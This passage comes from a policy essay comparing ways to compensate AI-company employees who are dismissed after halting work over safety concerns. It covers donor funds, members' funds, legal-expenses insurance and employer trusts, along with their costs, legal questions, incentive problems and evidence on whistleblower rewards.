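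If the fund pays in installments, it can stop if the evaluator finds a job with a comparable share grant. The fund also has to choose which share price to use in calculating the payments. If it uses the price on the day of the dismissal, it owes at most $3 million for the equity. If it uses the price on each vesting date and the shares triple in value, it owes $9 million. The vesting-date price matches the evaluator's real loss better, but no fund could safely promise it without a cap.

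The panel might struggle to get evidence. The evaluator's best proof is the test results, but federal trade-secret immunity would not clearly cover showing them to a panel that is deciding whether to approve a payment. The panel might have to rely on the evaluator's written objection, worded in general terms, and on the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish. It could check whether the company had skipped a step it publicly promised to take.

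The panel would also hear only the dismissed employees' side. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about why they were dismissed. OpenAI would have no reason to open its files to a fund set up to pay people it had dismissed.

A fund would also need to decide whether to cover employees who disclose information to private safety groups. In Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the hypothetical case, doubts that the law should protect such disclosures. The fund would need a rule before the first such claim arrived, because donors and employees might have different expectations.

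Donors could afford a few claims. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan. A grant of that size would cover ten dismissals like the one in the example, but barely a quarter of the 40-person case. Since future donations depend so much on the value of AI shares, a fund might have the least money when AI companies were doing badly and cutting staff. The fund should keep its reserves in cash or government bonds and promise only money it already has.

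### A members' fund modeled on strike funds

Unions use dues to pay members who strike. The United Auto Workers paid strikers $500 a week in 2023. At that rate, a striker would get $26,000 in a year, less than 1% of the evaluator's loss. An AI employees' fund would pay far fewer people than a union strike fund does, but it would pay each of them much more, and for years instead of a short time.

Under this design, the evaluator pays a premium every year and tells the fund when a halt happens. A committee of members from other companies, advised by an outside lawyer, decides whether the halt meets the fund's rules. Salary payments begin within weeks, and equity payments follow on the vesting dates. Members may judge a claim better than donors could because they know what a normal safety process looks like inside a developer, but they may also be friends or rivals of the person claiming.

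*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion in shares. If they had put 1% of that into a members' fund, it would have held $140 million, enough to cover all 40 dismissals. But most of them would probably not join, since many never expect to refuse work, and those who had already sold a lot of shares could cover their own losses.

A company that obtained the membership list would know which of its staff were considering a halt, and could quietly stop giving them important work. A law firm could hold the list and collect the premiums, so that members did not know one another's names. But then the committee could not be made up of members who knew the claimant's work and circumstances.

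A members' fund could also count as an insurance company. US states license insurers and require them to hold reserves, and a fund that promises a fixed payment in return for a premium would probably need a license. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society helps doctors with legal claims but keeps the right to refuse, which is partly why it does not count as an insurer. An AI fund could try to copy that arrangement, but its members could then never be certain of being paid, a serious drawback for someone deciding whether to risk $3 million.

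### Legal-expenses insurance

Insurance against legal costs is the most developed of the four designs. Many British households have it as part of their home insurance, and US federal employees can buy a policy that pays for a lawyer in disciplinary proceedings. The legal plans that American companies offer their staff usually exclude disputes with the employer, so an AI employee would need a separate policy.

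The evaluator would notify the insurer after the dismissal. A lawyer chosen by the insurer would estimate the evaluator's chance of winning, and British insurers generally pay only if it is above 50%. The insurer would then pay the evaluator's lawyer as the case went on, up to a limit. To insure the $150,000 in the example, each member would pay $120 a year if premiums only covered claims, or about $200 if the insurer kept 40% of premiums for costs and profit.

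Whether the case has a better than even chance of succeeding depends on the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, as the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies. The statute protects employees who report legal violations or refuse to take part in illegal activity. If the evaluator refused to approve a release because the company was lying about its test results, a lawyer might well support the claim. If the company had been honest about the results and the evaluator thought the model was too dangerous, the insurer would probably decline to pay.

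Insurers also avoid paying for losses their customers cause on purpose, and a safety halt is a choice. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer "is not liable for a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured". This rule might not stop an insurer from covering a halt, because courts have mostly applied it to people who meant to cause harm, and because the employer chooses whether to dismiss anyone. But an insurer could still exclude disputes that the employee knowingly provoked. A policy for AI staff would need to state explicitly that a good-faith refusal to work does not count as a deliberate act.

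Even a perfect policy would leave the evaluator $3.2 million short unless the case succeeded. But it would make a threat to sue more credible, and the employer might settle by offering part of the equity. Legal cover is also the easiest of the four to start with, since 40 claims would cost $6 million in total, and colleagues with similar cases could share a lawyer.

### Shares or cash that the employer places with a trustee

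When it hires an employee, the company could place their unvested shares, or cash of equal value, with an independent trustee. If the employee stayed, the shares would vest as usual. If the company dismissed the employee within a year of a recorded safety halt, the trustee would keep releasing shares on the original dates, unless the company proved to an arbitrator that it would have dismissed them anyway.

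Companies already do something similar for executives, whose contracts often release unvested shares at once if another company buys the firm and then dismisses them. Employers can also change vesting rules quickly to compete for staff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its vesting waiting period for new hires from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December. Without a waiting period, someone who left after four months, as Coxon left Anthropic, could have kept some equity.

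This design handles a mass halt best. If the company dismissed 40 people, the trustee would already hold their $120 million in shares, so nobody would have to find new money. The company would also pay for the dismissals itself. Under a donor-funded indemnity it would pay nothing, and managers may find dismissal easier to justify. The arbitrator could also lawfully examine test results, because the company would have agreed to that in advance under a duty of confidentiality.

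The weakness is that the employer has to volunteer. A company might do so to attract safety researchers, since the commitment would be expensive to fake. But the company would write the terms, and could define a safety halt so narrowly that almost nothing qualified. It could also punish the evaluator without dismissing them, by giving them dull work and no further share grants. The trust should therefore cover people who resign because the company has made their job intolerable, although such cases are harder to prove.

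A trust that covered everyone at a company would do more than one that covered only safety staff, both for individuals who halted work and for managers who wanted to pause without losing their best staff. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause would hit the staff working on frontier capabilities hardest, and that they could take their skills and inside knowledge to a rival developer. Their refusal to work would also slow a company most. But an employer might protect ten safety evaluators and leave out hundreds of people who train the models.

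| | Donor indemnity | Members' fund | Legal-expenses insurance | Employer's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | Dismissal after a reasonable halt | Dismissal of a paid-up member after a halt | A legal claim likely to succeed | Dismissal within a year of a recorded halt |
| Who decides | An independent panel | Members from other companies, with a lawyer | The insurer, on a lawyer's advice | An arbitrator |
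| What it pays | Legal fees, pay and some or all equity | Legal fees, pay and capped equity | Legal fees only | The unvested shares, or cash |
| When | Monthly, then on vesting dates | Within weeks, then on vesting dates | As the lawyer sends bills | On the original vesting dates |
| 40 dismissals at once | Probably runs out of money | Runs out of money | Can pay if its reserves are adequate | Can pay |
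| Main weakness | Donors' wealth and access to evidence | Too few members | Leaves about 95% of the loss | The employer must agree |

A sensible combination would be legal-expenses insurance to pay for the lawyer, a modest donor fund to cover a year's pay, and an employer's trust to cover the equity. The first two would cost about $350,000 per dismissal, or $280 per member a year on the assumptions above. Organizations outside the companies could set up the insurance and the donor fund without any developer's permission, but they could do little about the $3 million in equity.

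### How cover changes who joins and what they do

Adverse selection means that the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy cover. An employee who has just seen an alarming test result has a good reason to join today, while a colleague on an uncontroversial project doesn't. If the fund charges everyone $2,680, the colleague may leave, which raises the premium for those who remain and leads more of them to leave. In the example, the premium reaches $13,400 once only the 100 people most likely to halt are left.

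A waiting period is the usual way to stop people from joining a fund just before they refuse to work. The fund might refuse claims for halts within six months of joining. But an evaluator may learn of a danger only three weeks before a release, with no way to have foreseen it, and joining then would be too late. Signing up new hires by default, before they know what they will work on, would deal with the problem better, and so would a professional association that included the cover in its ordinary dues.

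Moral hazard means that people take more risks when someone else pays for the losses. A homeowner with full fire insurance may be careless with candles, and insurers rightly see that as a problem. A fund for safety halts also changes behavior, but some of that change is intended, because the fund exists to make people more willing to refuse dangerous work. If the number of halts tripled, the fund would be expensive, but it would still be a success if every halt was justified.

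The harmful kind of moral hazard is less obvious. An employee who expects to be fired for poor performance could announce a safety concern first and claim $3 million. Someone who already wants to leave could provoke a dismissal to collect the payout. A well-meaning employee might also halt work over a weak concern without asking colleagues to check it, because they would lose nothing by being wrong.

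A fund can pay only 70 or 80% of the loss, so that a halt always costs the employee something. The employee would then also keep some of the kind of credibility Coxon gained by giving up his shares. The fund can require a dated objection to a manager or safety team before the halt, except in an emergency. It can have reviewers check whether the employee's performance ratings fell before or after the objection, though employees may not be able to get their own files. It can also leave aside whether the danger turned out to be real, since people who stop work over an uncertain risk will sometimes be wrong. The fair test is whether a competent colleague with the same information could reasonably have done the same.

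Linked claims are the most serious financial problem, because colleagues see the same test results and react to the same events. Insurers usually manage such risks by spreading them over many unrelated customers or by buying insurance of their own. Only a few developers do this work, so a fund for their staff cannot spread its risk much. It could instead cap what it pays for any one event. A $10 million cap would give each of the 40 people $250,000, enough for a year's pay and some legal help, but only about 7% of their loss.

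Such a cap also weakens the scheme where it might do the most good, because each person's payment shrinks as more colleagues join the halt. A refusal by 40 researchers might stop a release, which one researcher's refusal rarely does. However, a company is much less likely to dismiss 40 scarce specialists than one, so the 20% chance of dismissal should fall as the group grows. Nobody knows how far it would fall, but at 2% the expected cost of a 40-person halt would be $2.68 million, less than the cost of one certain dismissal.

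### Tax, charity law and damages

US tax on a payment depends largely on whether the employee had a right to it. A payment under an agreement is usually income, while a gift made out of generosity generally is not. Strike pay normally counts as income, but in *United States v. Kaiser* (1960) the Supreme Court let a jury treat a union's help to one striker as a gift. Those payments depended on need, and the striker was not a union member when they began.

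Replacing equity could cost twice as much under a contract as it would through a true gift. When a company's restricted shares vest, the employee pays income tax on their value, which can come to about half for a well-paid Californian. Three million dollars in shares may be worth about $1.5 million after tax. A fund that made a true gift would need to give only $1.5 million to leave the evaluator as well off, while a fund bound by contract would have to pay the full $3 million because the payment would be taxed. But an employee cannot plan around a gift that nobody has promised, so more certain cover will probably cost more.

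A US charity may give money to individuals if it chooses them fairly from a broad group, keeps records and serves a charitable purpose, but donors cannot deduct gifts meant for one named person. Paying rent for someone who has lost their income fits these rules easily. Paying $3 million to a researcher who already owns valuable shares would be much harder to justify, even if the halt had helped the public. A charity also risks its tax exemption if selling ordinary insurance becomes a substantial part of its work, so it is poorly suited to running a scheme that charges premiums.

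*How to Stay Healthy and Well* was written by an anonymous insider who reports being threatened by the leader of an AI developer. The insider was living on savings, with no income and no equity to sell, and bodyguards alone cost at least $1,000 a day. A California lawyer arranged for an existing charity to receive tax-deductible donations and pay suppliers, such as security firms, directly. Paying suppliers directly makes it easier for the charity to show what the money was for, but it does not replace a salary or shares.

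Donors who do not need a tax deduction could pay employees directly or through a social welfare organization, which may also campaign for changes in the law. As of 2026, an individual can give away up to $15 million over a lifetime before owing federal gift tax, enough for four evaluators at $3.35 million each.

An employer that illegally dismisses an employee may argue that it owes less because a fund has already paid the employee. Courts generally reject this argument when the money came from an independent source. In *Arambula v. Wells* (1999), a California appeals court let an injured man claim lost wages from the driver who had hurt him, even though his family's company had kept paying him as a gift. The rule is weaker in breach-of-contract claims, which an employee might bring over shares. Money from the employer's own trust would almost certainly reduce what the employer owed.

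The fund and the company could therefore both pay the evaluator for the same loss. A fund should require the employee to repay it from any damages for that loss, after legal costs, so that the money can help someone else. It should also let the employee look for work immediately. Courts expect a dismissed employee to seek a comparable job and may reduce damages if they don't, so a fund that stopped all payments when someone accepted a lower-paid position could hurt their lawsuit as well as their career.

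A developer might also sue the fund, arguing that it had paid staff to stop working. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), California's highest court held that persuading at-will employees to leave is unlawful only if it involves some other wrongful act. Under that rule, the fund looks fairly safe if it compensates people for being dismissed after they made their own decision. Offering a particular researcher money to walk out the week before a launch would be far riskier, especially if the person offering it owned shares in a rival.

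### Does money change what employees do?

The best-known evidence on whether financial rewards lead employees to report wrongdoing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Health-care fraud often cheats the government, so employees who expose it can earn a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care cases, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were usually unavailable.

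That is a large difference, especially since reporting was dangerous. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, forced out or given significantly different work. But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, billing fraud leaves records that ordinary staff can read. The study also could include only discovered frauds, so rewards may partly have changed who exposed a fraud first rather than how many frauds came out.

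Dey and colleagues, whose work on whistleblowers' careers appears above, had a better way to isolate the effect of money. They used appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act lawsuits more attractive to whistleblowers in some parts of the country. Employees there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of them settled. This is evidence against the fear that bigger rewards mostly attract worthless claims.

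*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants played managers, employees and members of the public. Managers could break rules to benefit the firm while harming the public, and employees could report them at a cost to themselves. The researchers varied whether reporting earned a reward, whether the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower, and how visible the harm was.

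Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken their wish for public approval. Public judgment encouraged reporting when people could see the harm, but discouraged it when they could not. This is worrying for AI insiders, who often know of dangers the public cannot see. Even with compensation, a halt over a test result that must stay secret could attract more blame than sympathy.

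Neither the fraud study nor the experiment measured whether anyone stopped working. The employees in both could gain from acting, while an indemnity only returns what a person has lost, which will probably motivate people less. The stakes in the experiment were also tiny compared with $3 million in shares. Fraud has usually happened by the time someone reports it, and a court can later decide whether the report was true. But an employee who halts training acts on a danger that may never materialize, and if the halt works, there may be nothing to show that it was necessary.

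*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey that could give more direct evidence by asking researchers at AI developers what would make them willing to step away from their work. The survey could also ask one randomly chosen group to assume that a fund would cover a year's pay and legal costs, and another to assume that it would also replace their unvested shares. People often overestimate their own courage in surveys, but comparing the groups would still suggest whether equity is the main obstacle. If full cover barely changed the answers, donors would have little reason to raise $134 million.
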